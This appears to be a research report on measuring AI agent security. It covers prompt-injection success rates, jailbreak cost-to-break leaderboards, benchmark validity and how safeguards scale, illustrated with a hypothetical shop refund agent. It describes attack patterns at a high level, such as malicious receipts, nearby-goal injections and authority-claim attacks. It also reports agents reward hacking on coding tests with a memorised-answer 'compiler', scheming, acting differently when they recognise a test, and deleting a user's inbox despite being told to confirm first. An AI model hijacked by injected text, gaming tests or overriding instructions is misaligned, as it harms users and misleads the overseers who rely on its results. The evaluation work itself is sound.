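AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard rose from 26.0% after two rounds to 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Attacks on banking and messaging tasks had stopped improving by the sixth round, but attacks on travel tasks improved mostly after that. A small budget of attack rounds can therefore make a defence look effective when it only takes longer to break. Testers can check for this by reporting the success rate at several budgets and seeing whether it is still rising at the largest.

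Automated attackers can search poorly for attacks, which is another reason to treat their success rates as minimums. When Ma and colleagues told the attacking model why its attempts had failed and gave it PIGuard's internal scores, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The model concentrated on getting past the filter and produced attacks that were less effective on the agent. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so the drop doesn't mean that PIGuard is safer when attackers understand it.

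Attacking each defence for the same number of rounds does not guarantee an equally strong test. Progent and DRIFT both rely on a second language model. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed their attacks against versions that used a cheaper model, then measured success against versions that used GPT-4o. The attacks were therefore less well fitted to these two defences than to PIGuard, which may explain part of the difference in success rates. No single attack method is best against every defence. At the same budget, AutoDojo beat or equalled four earlier adaptive methods against every defence except DRIFT. A fairer test would use several methods on each defence and report the highest success rate.

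### Success by number of attempts

CAISI also tried the same attacks repeatedly. Across five attack goals, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% within 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate within 25 attempts would be almost 100%. Instead, the attack failed all 25 times in about a fifth of cases, which suggests that repeating an attack is of limited use when it doesn't suit the task.

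Trying different attacks seems to work better. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents break their rules in 44 simulated scenarios. The agents ran on 22 models, whose names the organisers hid. An automated judge scored each attempt, and government experts reviewed appeals. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded, including some against every model.

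The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, most models broke the rules in nearly all scenarios. This is roughly what independent attempts would produce, since if each attempt has a 40% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed 99% of the time. The benchmark has about 107 attacks per scenario, so the ten attempts probably used different attacks.

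These results describe an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks. In the competition, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, because participants were still experimenting. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, the rates for individual models ranged from 1.5% to 6.7%. The competition paper also gives an average success rate of 12.7%, with 27.1% for indirect injections and 5.7% for direct attacks. Since no model's rate was above 6.7%, these averages must have been counted differently, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

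The competition's ranking of models is also uncertain because participants did not put equal effort into attacking each one. Gray Swan lists an anonymous model called Orion with an attack success rate of 4.64% over 35,350 chats and o3-mini with 4.75% over 63,831. The rates are almost the same, but Orion joined near the end and faced just over half as many attempts. Late entry could also make a model look worse because participants had more practice by then, as the organisers warn about OpenAI's o3.

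*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with 464 participants and 13 models. Of 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and again every model failed at least once. The overall rate was similar to the earlier competition's, but the scenarios, models and participants had changed, so this doesn't mean that agents had made no progress. Developers can get more up-to-date results from repeated rounds, which *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists from late 2025 to August 2026.

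The most useful figure for the shop is the attack success rate within the number of attempts an attacker will get. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, for example, allows 15 attacks, and its rates run from 2.3% to 94.3%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. If the shop suspends an account after five suspicious claims, it should measure success within five attempts, but a fraudster with ten accounts would get fifty.

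### Cost to break

Testers can also report how much an attacker would have to spend to find an attack that works. In July 2026, the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI published a ranking of this kind, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested whether models would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from 67 known techniques. An attack counted as a "universal jailbreak" if it obtained harmful answers to at least 75% of the requests in one of five subject areas.

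The main measure is the average cost per jailbreak found. The researchers found 63 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than about $14,200.

Since an attacker needs only one jailbreak, they also estimated the cost of the first success:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts needed to check each attack.

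A sensible attacker would try each attack on eight requests and run the full check of about 100 requests only if the attack looked promising. For Grok, this would cost $102 to $206 in the four areas where any attack worked. Checking every attack in full would cost $719 to $954. The estimate also depends on the formula. For help with cyberattacks, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives Grok's cost as $24, while this calculation gives $206. The dollar amounts are therefore rough, but the order of the models stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

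The $14,200 is best read as a rough threshold. It comes from the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate is probably below 0.3%, so an attacker would need at least 333 attempts on average. But even at a rate of 0.3%, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding a jailbreak in the first 100 attempts. The researchers also give the same $14,200 for both models, for all five areas, and with or without the quick check, although their formula implies that these costs should differ.

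The estimate also covers only the kinds of attack tested. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Even without adaptation, skill makes a large difference. When an experienced tester chose the combinations, 385 of 500 attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 63 of 1,000 random ones. The automated judges also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had checked. A narrower attack can do harm even if it doesn't work on 75% of requests. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a jailbreak obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that FAR.AI could not break. A failed search therefore shows only that this kind of search found nothing at this level of effort.

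The leaderboard measures safeguards against misuse, not the safety of agents' actions. The researchers sent chat messages to the models and scored the text answers, without giving the models any tools. A model that refuses to help with weapons could still obey malicious instructions in a receipt, so the shop can't use these prices to choose a model for its refund agent.

The shop could apply the same measure to its own agent, however. If finding a receipt that fools the agent costs $1,000 and the receipt works only once, for $400, a fraudster who wants a profit will go elsewhere. If he can reuse it, he profits from the third refund onwards. The shop would therefore need to estimate both the cost of finding an attack and how many times it will work before staff notice it.

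### Worst cases and ordinary use

Success rates measured with determined attackers can greatly overstate everyday risk. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) gave attackers ample computing power and broke 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of the defences. Few fraudsters have such resources, and most requests contain no attack. Suppose the shop receives 100,000 requests a month, of which 100 are malicious, and that well-known attacks succeed 1% of the time and adaptive ones 28%. The shop will make one improper payment a month if all the fraudsters use well-known attacks and 28 if they all adapt, which is still only 0.028% of all requests.

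But everyday risk can rise quickly, because attackers can copy one another. In the 2025 competition, attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on others too, and one attack template succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Once someone shares a receipt that fools the refund agent, other fraudsters can use it without any skill.

The right figure depends on the decision. To forecast next month's losses, the shop should use the mix of attacks it actually receives and update the forecast as that mix changes. To choose between two defences, it needs adaptive tests with equal budgets. To decide whether the agent may see customers' bank details, where one leak could be unacceptable, it should rely on results from the strongest attack testers can find. It should also look at each attack goal separately. CAISI's average of 57% combined goals as different as sending a harmless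 email and stealing a user's files, and the theft succeeded less often but would do far more damage. Rerunning a fixed set of attacks after every update is still an easy way to catch real weaknesses, though passing proves little.

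## Whether benchmark scores measure safety

A test can include thousands of runs and a determined attacker and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named for. If the shop's "fraud test" counted every refund above $50 as fraud, it would mostly measure the prices of refunded items. More runs would narrow the confidence interval without making the result more relevant to fraud.

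### What agent benchmarks cover

Li, Fung and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks for agent safety, published between April 2023 and March 2026. Thirty-four run in sandboxes, which are isolated settings, usually with simplified tools. Four run real software in containers, one uses live websites, and one uses a language model to generate the tools' replies. Twenty-four of the 40 score safety but not usefulness, and only two weight failures by severity.

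None of the 40 benchmarks is mainly about robustness, though seven touch on it. The survey uses this word for whether an agent behaves the same way when someone rewords a request, whether early errors spread through a task, and whether the agent acts on things it has made up. Suppose the refund agent asks for approval when a customer wants "$180 back" but not when he wants "$30 back on each of six lamps". A test with only the first wording would miss the fault.

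These counts depend on one researcher's initial judgment of which risks each benchmark covers. Language models then suggested corrections, but there was no independent second reading. The survey also places AgentDojo among the more realistic benchmarks that run in containers, although AgentDojo's original bank and inbox are simple Python objects.

### Agreement between benchmarks

If several benchmarks measured one general property called safety, they would rank models in a similar order. Li, Fung and colleagues checked this in a survey of twelve models and four benchmarks. AgentHarm gives agents openly harmful requests. InjecAgent and AgentDojo hide instructions in material the agent reads. ODCV-Bench puts the agent under pressure to reach a target by breaking a rule. The table shows the percentage of unsafe results. The last column is not in the survey; it reverses the survey's AgentDojo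 scores so that they also show unsafe results.

| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench | AgentDojo, as published | AgentDojo, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 0 | 24 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4 | 0 | 36 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 45 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6 | 0 | 33 | 55 | 45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 0 | 39 | 50 | 50 |
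| MiniMax M2.7 | 12 | 0 | 35 | 89 | 11 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12 | 0 | 25 | 97 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 16 | 0 | 36 | 76 | 24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 97 | 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 2 | 67 | 40 | 60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 42 | 16 | 92 | 8 |

To measure agreement, the survey used Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the benchmarks rank the models identically. For the eleven models with complete results, W was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94. The researchers concluded that the rankings agreed no more than random ones would and that the benchmarks seem to measure independent kinds of safety.

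But random rankings from four benchmarks have an average W of 0.25. A value as low as 0.10 can arise by chance or because one of the four columns is scored in the opposite direction from the others.

### The direction of the AgentDojo score

The survey calculated the attack success rate on AgentDojo as 1 minus "security". *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a "security function" for each attack, which checks whether the attacker has achieved his goal. Invariant Labs, which helped develop the benchmark, describes security in the same way. Under this definition, a high security score means that many attacks succeeded. Subtracting it from 1 gives the share that failed, so the survey's 100% attack success rate would mean that every attack failed.

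The survey ran AgentDojo through Inspect, a framework for testing models, and Inspect's version may follow a different convention for scoring security. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* documentation contradicts itself on this point. It defines security as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, then adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets, which is the opposite.

Other results make a reversal likely. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), language models attacked other models in 21 scenarios and defeated Claude Opus 4.6 in 7.9% of contests and GPT-5.4 in 9.5%. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) found that a fixed attack on AgentDojo succeeded in at most 2.2% of cases against seven models, most of them released later in 2026. AgentDojo's standard attack, which dates from 2024, is therefore unlikely to have worked every time against Opus and GPT-5.4. For the attack to succeed 100% of the time,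 a model would also have to carry out the attacker's goal in all of the roughly 250 cases.

Llama 4 Maverick's results are some evidence that the scores were published the right way round. It was by far the easiest model to divert on InjecAgent, which fits an attack success rate of 92% on AgentDojo better than one of 8%. Li, Fung and colleagues also noticed the 100% results and attributed them to capable agents that follow every instruction, including injected ones. They point out that the model rankings were similar across most of AgentDojo's groups of tasks, but the rankings would be just as consistent if the scores were reversed. The scores are probably reversed, but this is unconfirmed. Anyone with the transcripts could settle the question by reading a few runs.

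The effect on W is large. For n models and m benchmarks,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n) − mT).

S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank across the benchmarks and the average total. T corrects for ties and is the sum of t³ − t over all groups of t tied models. With n = 11, m = 4 and T = 1,068, the denominator is 16,848. The published AgentDojo column gives an S of 267 and a W of 0.19. The survey's 0.10 may differ because of rounding or another treatment of ties. Reversing the column raises S to 784 and W to 0.56 (p ≈ 0.01), and raises the average rank correlation between two benchmarks from about zero to 0.46.

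Much of this agreement comes from Grok 4.20, which would be the least safe of the eleven models on every benchmark. The other ten all score zero on InjecAgent, so it can't rank them. Without Grok, W for the remaining three benchmarks is 0.48, with a p-value of about 0.17, so even the corrected data are weak evidence that the benchmarks agree about ordinary models.

If the column is reversed, the survey's main result no longer holds, and a shop that used it to choose a model for its refund agent could have picked one of the easiest to hijack. But the benchmarks would still disagree about some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, would tie for safest on AgentDojo but have the second-highest rate of rule-breaking on ODCV-Bench. The refund agent needs to resist both a fraudster's instructions and pressure to meet a target, and a model that resists one may not resist the other.

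### Different scores for the same property

Tests of the same property can also give different results. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four wordings of the same malicious instructions on GPT-4o. The attack success rate was 3.7% with the least effective wording and 53.1% with the most effective. At least one of the four wordings worked in 60.6% of cases. A score from one wording therefore measures resistance to that wording, and the wording now used as standard was adopted because it worked best on the models of 2024.

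The version of the benchmark also matters. For the same GPT-4o model and wording, Inspect Evals lists an attack success rate of 47.7% from AgentDojo's leaderboard and 31.4% from the Inspect Evals version. The model completed almost the same share of ordinary tasks in both, 69.1% and 68.8%, so the agent seems to have been about equally capable. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, an earlier adaptation, also fixed some bugs in the original tasks.

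A change in the mix of tasks may explain part of the gap. AgentDojo pairs every user task in a group with every attacker goal in that group. The original office group has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which make 240 of the benchmark's 629 cases. Inspect's version has 14 goals for the same 40 tasks, which make 560 of 944 cases. If attacks succeed less often on office tasks than on others, the larger share of office cases lowers the average attack success rate even if no agent becomes safer.

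Scores also depend on what the attacker wants. In most injection tests, the attacker's goal is unrelated to the user's task, such as sending money to a stranger. *On Task, Off Track* also tested goals close to what the user had asked for. In the shop, a malicious receipt might get the agent to refund $80 instead of $30 on the right order. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo.

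| Model | Unrelated goal, one attempt | Unrelated goal, three attempts | Nearby wrong result, one attempt | Nearby wrong result, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 10.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 16.4 |
| Meta SecAlign | 1.6 | 1.6 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 13.1 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 2.3 | 13.7 | 32.4 |
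| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.2 | 5.9 | 16.4 | 32.2 |

When attackers have an unrelated goal and one attempt, the models' attack success rates are nearly the same. Judging by the percentages, each model probably faced about 130 cases, so each rate reflects at most three successful attacks. When the goals are close to the agent's task, the rates for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of four. These goals are the more realistic test for the shop, because a fraudster can seek an inflated refund without making the agent leave its task.

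The attacker's goal can also change which model looks safest. On the paper's language tasks, attacks with openly harmful goals succeeded least often against Claude Opus 5, at 4.1%, but attacks seeking a merely incorrect result succeeded against it 19.2% of the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate for incorrect results, at 9.6%.

*Adaptive Adversaries* found similar reversals between scenarios in one benchmark. In a scenario about protecting a secret, attackers defeated Claude Opus 4.6 in 30 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3. In another, where the attacker falsely claims authority, attackers defeated Opus in none, GPT-5.4 in 1 and Gemini in 26. Further tests in July showed the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be noise.

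An overall score therefore depends on how many scenarios of each kind the designers wrote. In the main experiment, Opus and GPT-5.4 lost 25 and 30 of 315 contests, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The secret-keeping scenario accounted for 9 of the losses by Opus and 1 by GPT-5.4. If the benchmark had four scenarios like it instead of one, and each model lost as often in all four, Opus would lose about 14% of contests and GPT-5.4 about 9%. The shop should look at results for scenarios like its own before looking at an average.

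### What the scorer counts

Twenty-eight of the 40 benchmarks in the survey use fixed rules to decide whether an agent acted unsafely. Rules are consistent, but they can be too strict or too loose. AgentDojo's check requires the agent to complete the attacker's goal with the correct details. If the refund agent tried to send $400 to a fraudster but mistyped the account number, the check would record a failed attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore also reports a relaxed score that includes attempts with wrong or missing details. In WASP, a test of web agents that the survey describes, attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents were often too incompetent to finish what the attacker wanted.

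An agent can get a perfect safety score by not acting. In *Render Before Reading*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo with its default instructions. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the agent had often put off financial actions because the request lacked details. They then told it that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. Results obtained with this instruction, like those with AgentDyn's similar one, may not apply to an agent that is free to ask. A shop should also check how often its agent does nothing.

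Faults in the test itself can make an attack fail or seem to succeed. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) sets three conditions for a valid attack scenario:

1. The malicious text has to be in a place that exists in the test environment. Otherwise the run must stop, because an attack the agent could never read would count as one it resisted.
2. The rule for success has to specify a detail that only the attacker would want. If any refund counted, the customer's genuine $30 refund would register as a successful attack.
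3. The environment has to contain what the agent needs for the user's task. If the order is missing, the agent may stop before it reaches the receipt.

The shop can check the whole test by replacing the agent with each of two simple programs. One that always carries out the hidden instructions should have an attack success rate of 100%, and one that does nothing should have a rate of zero. If the results are the other way round, the scale is reversed. This check takes a few minutes and would have revealed whether the survey's AgentDojo column was correct.

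### Model judges as scorers

Fixed rules can't decide whether a message to a customer was misleading, so some benchmarks use a language model as the judge. The survey calls this the dominant method, but by its count, only 7 of the 40 benchmarks use a model judge alone and 4 more combine a model judge with rules.

The survey lists several biases of such judges. Changing the order of two answers can make about 40% of a judge's verdicts inconsistent. Judges also inflate the scores of longer answers by about 15% and favour their own output by 5 to 7%. These figures come from particular judges and tasks and may differ for others. Self-preference is a concern for the survey's own AgentHarm results, since GPT-5.4 judged every model, including itself, and tied for the best score. ODCV-Bench reduces this problem by using four judges and excluding each judge's verdicts on its own model family. Agreement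 between its judges was 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa that works for any number of judges.

But four judges can agree and all be wrong, particularly if someone is trying to deceive them. Debenedetti and colleagues chose fixed rules to score AgentDojo because an instruction that hijacks the agent might also hijack a model that reads the transcript, and that model would then miss the most effective attacks.

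Even an honest mistake rate can hide an improvement. Let h be the share of unsafe runs that the judge flags and f the share of safe runs that it flags wrongly. If the true unsafe rate is p, the judge reports

q = hp + f(1 − p), so p = (q − f) / (h − f).

Suppose the shop's judge flags 90% of unsafe runs and 3% of safe ones. A new guardrail lowers the true unsafe rate from 5% to 1%. The share of runs the judge flags falls from 7.35% to 3.87%, so a fivefold improvement looks like a twofold one. The shop could use the formula to recover the true rates if it knew h and f exactly. But if it estimated f from 200 safe runs, the standard error would be about 1.2 percentage points, more than the 1% unsafe rate it is trying to measure.

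For rare failures, it is better to have staff read every run the judge flags. Out of 10,000 runs with the new guardrail, the judge would flag 387, and staff would find that about 90 were really unsafe. They should also read a random sample of the other 9,613. If they read 300 and found them all safe, the miss rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three, which would mean about 96 more unsafe runs. The shop could then claim an unsafe rate below about 1.9%, nearly double the true rate. It can learn more about misses by testing the judge on runs that staff already know to be unsafe. These should include unusual failures as well as obvious ones, since FAR.AI's judges, as described earlier, missed almost a quarter of successful jailbreaks.

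### Unrealistic environments

Simplified tools make tests faster. According to the survey, ToolEmu needs about 15 minutes for work that would take about 8 hours in a real sandbox, because a language model generates the tools' replies. But almost a third of the failures it identified were false alarms. For example, a simulated tool might accept a command that real software would reject.

Li, Fung and colleagues argue that simplified environments usually make agents look too safe. In OpenAgentSafety, which gives agents real tools in containers, agents acted unsafely in 50 to 86% of the tasks that gave them an opportunity to, even though the users asked for nothing harmful. The rate for the safest agent in ToolEmu was 23.9%. The two benchmarks use different tasks, models and definitions of failure, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from realism. To find out, researchers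 would have to run the same agent on the same tasks in both environments.

Small changes to the test environment can greatly raise or lower an agent's score. The survey cites a 2026 study of scheming, where agents pursue hidden goals of their own. Removing one tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%, while closer oversight increased it by up to 25% in some cases. Developers who each tested only one version of this environment could therefore honestly report very different rates.

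The shop can get closer to real conditions by copying its order system, filling the copy with invented customers, and replaying old requests. The copy should keep problems such as slow replies, duplicate orders and blurred receipts, because these may lead the agent to guess.

### Leaked test items

A public benchmark gradually becomes easier if developers train on its contents. AgentDojo's tasks and attack texts have been public since 2024. In AgentDyn, Li and colleagues found that the standard attack often worked on GPT-4o but succeeded only 0.9% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.0% on GPT-5.1. AgentDyn's tasks were new, so memorised answers to AgentDojo's tasks can't alone explain the low rates. The two models may have learned to recognise the attack's wording or become generally better at ignoring instructions from strangers.

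Attacks designed around AgentDyn's scenarios raised success rates only to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% for GPT-5.1, which points to a real improvement. But *On Task, Off Track* reports much higher success rates for nearby goals, which shows that resistance to familiar attacks doesn't fully carry over to unfamiliar ones.

A tester can look for leaks by writing new items of the same kind and difficulty. If an agent does much better on the old items, it has probably seen them or something very similar. Keeping some items secret prevents the problem, and the UK and US institutes have not published the stronger attacks they developed for AgentDojo. But secrecy also makes a benchmark harder for outsiders to check. They can question the direction of AgentDojo's scores because its definitions and the survey's table are public. They couldn't do the same for a private benchmark, so its owner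 should at least let an independent group inspect the items and scoring code.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition of a test, can change its behaviour, as the anti-scheming experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research indicated.

Many benchmarks would be easy for an agent to recognise. In AgentDojo, the user is always Emma Johnson of Blue Sparrow Tech, and the original attack text is in the published paper. An agent that recognises a benchmark might behave especially well because it expects someone to examine the run, or it might take a risk because it has concluded that the money isn't real.

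Evaluators can look for the effect by searching the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Suppose the refund agent makes such remarks in 600 of 1,000 runs and never acts unsafely in those, but makes an improper payment in 20 of the other 400. The overall unsafe rate is 2%, while the rate in the runs without remarks is 5%. The higher figure may be closer to the rate in real use, but an agent can recognise a test without writing it down, and the 400 runs may contain harder requests.

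An experiment avoids the second difficulty. The shop could take 1,000 requests and randomly give half obvious signs of a test, such as order numbers that all end in 000 and a customer called Test User. The other half would keep realistic names and numbers. If the agent behaves better with the obvious signs, awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, and the realistic half gives the better estimate. If there is no difference, the agent may be unaffected, or it may have recognised both halves as tests. The only direct check on that last possibility is to compare test results with a sample of the agent's real work.

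### Real incidents as a check

Incidents show whether tests cover the failures that matter, but the survey found no benchmark whose results anyone had validated against data on real incidents. As an example of what such a comparison could reveal, it cites a February 2026 post on X in which Summer Yue wrote that she had told her agent, OpenClaw, to confirm before acting and then watched it rapidly delete her inbox.

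Earlier tests had shown similar behavior in agents. ST-WebAgentBench, published in 2024, requires agents to ask before deleting records, and the agents tested on it broke a rule in more than a third of the tasks they completed. The survey connects the incident with the loss of instructions during long tasks. An agent on a long task can run out of room for text, and its software then replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. If the summary leaves out the instruction to ask first, the agent continues without it. None of the 40 benchmarks checks whether these summaries keep safety instructions.

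A refund agent that handles one short request at a time would rarely face this problem, but one that works through a day's cases in a single conversation might. The shop could test for it by stating the $50 rule at the start, making the conversation long enough to force a summary, and then presenting a $180 claim.

A single post on social media can't show how common the failure is. People also report dramatic incidents more readily than minor ones, such as a small overpayment that nobody notices. Incident reports are therefore better for finding gaps in a test than for estimating how often the agent acts unsafely. To estimate that rate, the shop would have to audit a random sample of ordinary cases.

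### A reporting standard

The survey's full comparison covers the 40 benchmarks and five related datasets and defences. Of these 45 entries, 26 lack a basic detail such as the number of tasks or tools. Li, Fung and colleagues propose that every new benchmark report at least eight things. The table shows how they apply to the shop's test.

| What to report | For the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Threat model and the agent's authority | A customer who can send messages and files; an agent that can pay up to $50 without approval |
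| Realism of the environment | A copy of the shop's software with invented customers |
| A joint measure of safety and usefulness | The share of requests completed with no rule broken |
| Over-refusal | The share of legitimate refunds the agent refuses |
| Severity of harm | Money lost per 1,000 requests, with leaks of bank details listed separately |
| Variation between runs | Results of repeated runs, with a 95% confidence interval |
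| How people audited any model judge | The number of flagged and unflagged runs that staff read, and the mistakes they found |
| Correlation with general ability | Several models' safety scores beside their scores on ordinary tasks |

The correlation between safety scores and general capability matters because a safety benchmark may largely measure competence. If models that are better at ordinary tasks always get better safety scores, a developer could claim progress on safety just by making its model more capable. But a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is valid, since random scores would also have a low correlation with capability.

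The researchers also want the field to agree on 8 to 10 benchmarks covering all the main risks. This would make results easier to compare, but it would give developers a small, fixed target to train on, so the benchmarks would need new items regularly.

The standard leaves out two safeguards that take little effort: running agents with known behaviour through the scorer, which would catch a reversed scale, and publishing complete transcripts. The survey's public release includes summaries of its runs but omits about 700 megabytes of original logs, which would show directly whether Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed the attackers in every case or in none.

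## Whether a technique still works as agents become more capable

Even a valid benchmark provides evidence about only the agents researchers tested. The shop will eventually replace its refund agent's model, give the agent more tools and longer tasks, and train it further. Each of these changes can weaken a safeguard that did well in earlier tests.

### Five kinds of growth

The table lists five things that can grow separately. For each, it gives a graph the shop could draw and a pattern that would be a warning sign.

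| What grows | What to plot | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Model capability | Share of failures the safeguard removes, for successive models | The share falls with each stronger model |
| Task length | Unsafe rate by number of steps, with and without the safeguard | The two lines meet on long tasks |
| Tools and agents | Unsafe rate and over-blocking by number of tools or agents | Either rate climbs as the shop adds more |
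| Optimisation pressure | The training measure and a measure kept out of training, as training continues | The first keeps rising while the second levels off or falls |
| Human labour | Staff time per request, and the share of planted errors staff catch | Staff have less time per case and catch fewer errors |

When comparing how well a technique works on less and more capable agents, the share of failures it removes is more informative than the drop in percentage points. If a guardrail cuts the unsafe rate from 10% to 5% on an old model and from 2% to 1% on a new one, the drop shrinks from 5 points to 1, but the guardrail still removes half the failures.

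Errors accumulate over long tasks, as described earlier. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on office tasks that needed between one and seven rounds of tool calls. It handled 82.3% of the one-round tasks correctly and 51.2% of the seven-round tasks. If every round had the same independent chance of success, the seven-round figure would have been about 26% (0.823⁷), so errors accumulated more slowly than this simple model predicts. However, most of the tasks had one to three rounds, so the seven-round figure is probably based on few cases.

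The score also fell from 78.2% with one available tool to 62.3% with seven. Tasks with more tools may need more rounds, so these results don't separate the two effects. The agent had no guardrail, so the results don't show whether a guardrail would help more or less on the harder tasks.

Programming agents show a sharper decline. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programs to write, from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests, each covering one feature, while hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates was at most 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 points for programs over 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points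 for every tenfold increase in size, although the fit was loose (R² = 0.21).

The researchers treat this gap as a measure of reward hacking. Some of the gap clearly came from reward hacking, since one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers. But an agent that honestly tried and failed to make the features work together would produce the same gap. Stronger models had smaller gaps, perhaps because they program better rather than because they cheat less.

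Long conversations can change a model's behaviour too. Li and colleagues cite work in which refusal rates shifted by 30 to 70% once the text exceeded 100,000 tokens. They also warn that tests of single agents can't predict failures that arise between agents, such as errors that spread from one to another. The number of pairs that could fail this way grows quickly, from one with two agents to 45 with ten. In the shop, testing each agent separately would miss a case where one passes on a doubtful receipt with a note and another takes the note as approval to pay.

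Human labour often grows more slowly than the work it has to cover. Suppose staff must approve 3,000 refunds a month and spend two minutes on each, for a total of 100 hours. If the number of refunds grows tenfold and staff hours stay the same, each refund gets 12 seconds. Anthropic's testers, as described earlier, caught fewer dangerous commands as approval requests piled up.

### Instructions and a guardrail on six models

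Naik and colleagues also compared two safeguards on six models. Their benchmark, GuardianAgentBench, has 580 tasks in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. In 182 of them, the researchers altered the tools' output, for instance by leaving out data or adding hidden instructions. A run counted as correct only if both the agent's answer and its sequence of tool calls were right.

One safeguard was a set of safety instructions added to the agent's prompt. The other was a guardrail that checked, before each tool call ran, whether its details were valid, whether the agent had skipped a tool it needed, and whether the call was unnecessary. If the guardrail found a fault, it explained the problem and let the agent retry up to twice before blocking the call and alerting a person.

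The table shows four of the models. The last column divides the guardrail's gain by the share of tasks the model originally failed.

| Model | Score with no safeguard | Gain from instructions | Gain from guardrail | Share of failures the guardrail removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7 | +0.4 | +5.7 | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.3 | +0.3 | +2.9 | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 70.8 | −0.3 | +2.8 | 10% |
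| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2 | +5.5 | +7.7 | 22% |

The instructions had almost no effect on the three strongest models. A change of 0.3 or 0.4 points is about two tasks out of 580, which could easily be chance. On Opus, the guardrail beat the instructions by 5.3 points. The guardrail also removed about the same share of failures from the strongest model in the table as from the weakest, so there is no sign that it became less effective as capability rose. But the four scores span less than ten points, so this is weak evidence about much stronger models.

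The results for Opus are unlikely to be due to chance. With the guardrail, Opus passed 30 of the 151 tasks it had failed without it, and failed 2 of the 429 it had passed. If the guardrail had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 2 would occur about once in four million tries. However, Opus still failed four-fifths of the tasks it had originally failed.

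This benchmark measures correct tool use in general, so failing to check a calendar counts as much as leaking data. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also wrote the tasks, judged the results and ran the guardrail. The guardrail may therefore have steered agents towards behaviour that this particular judge marks as correct. The judge's verdicts matched people's in 56 of 60 sampled cases, which suggests that it is accurate but doesn't rule out a shared bias. Repeating the experiment with a guardrail from another developer would help to test for that bias.

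### A written guide that did work

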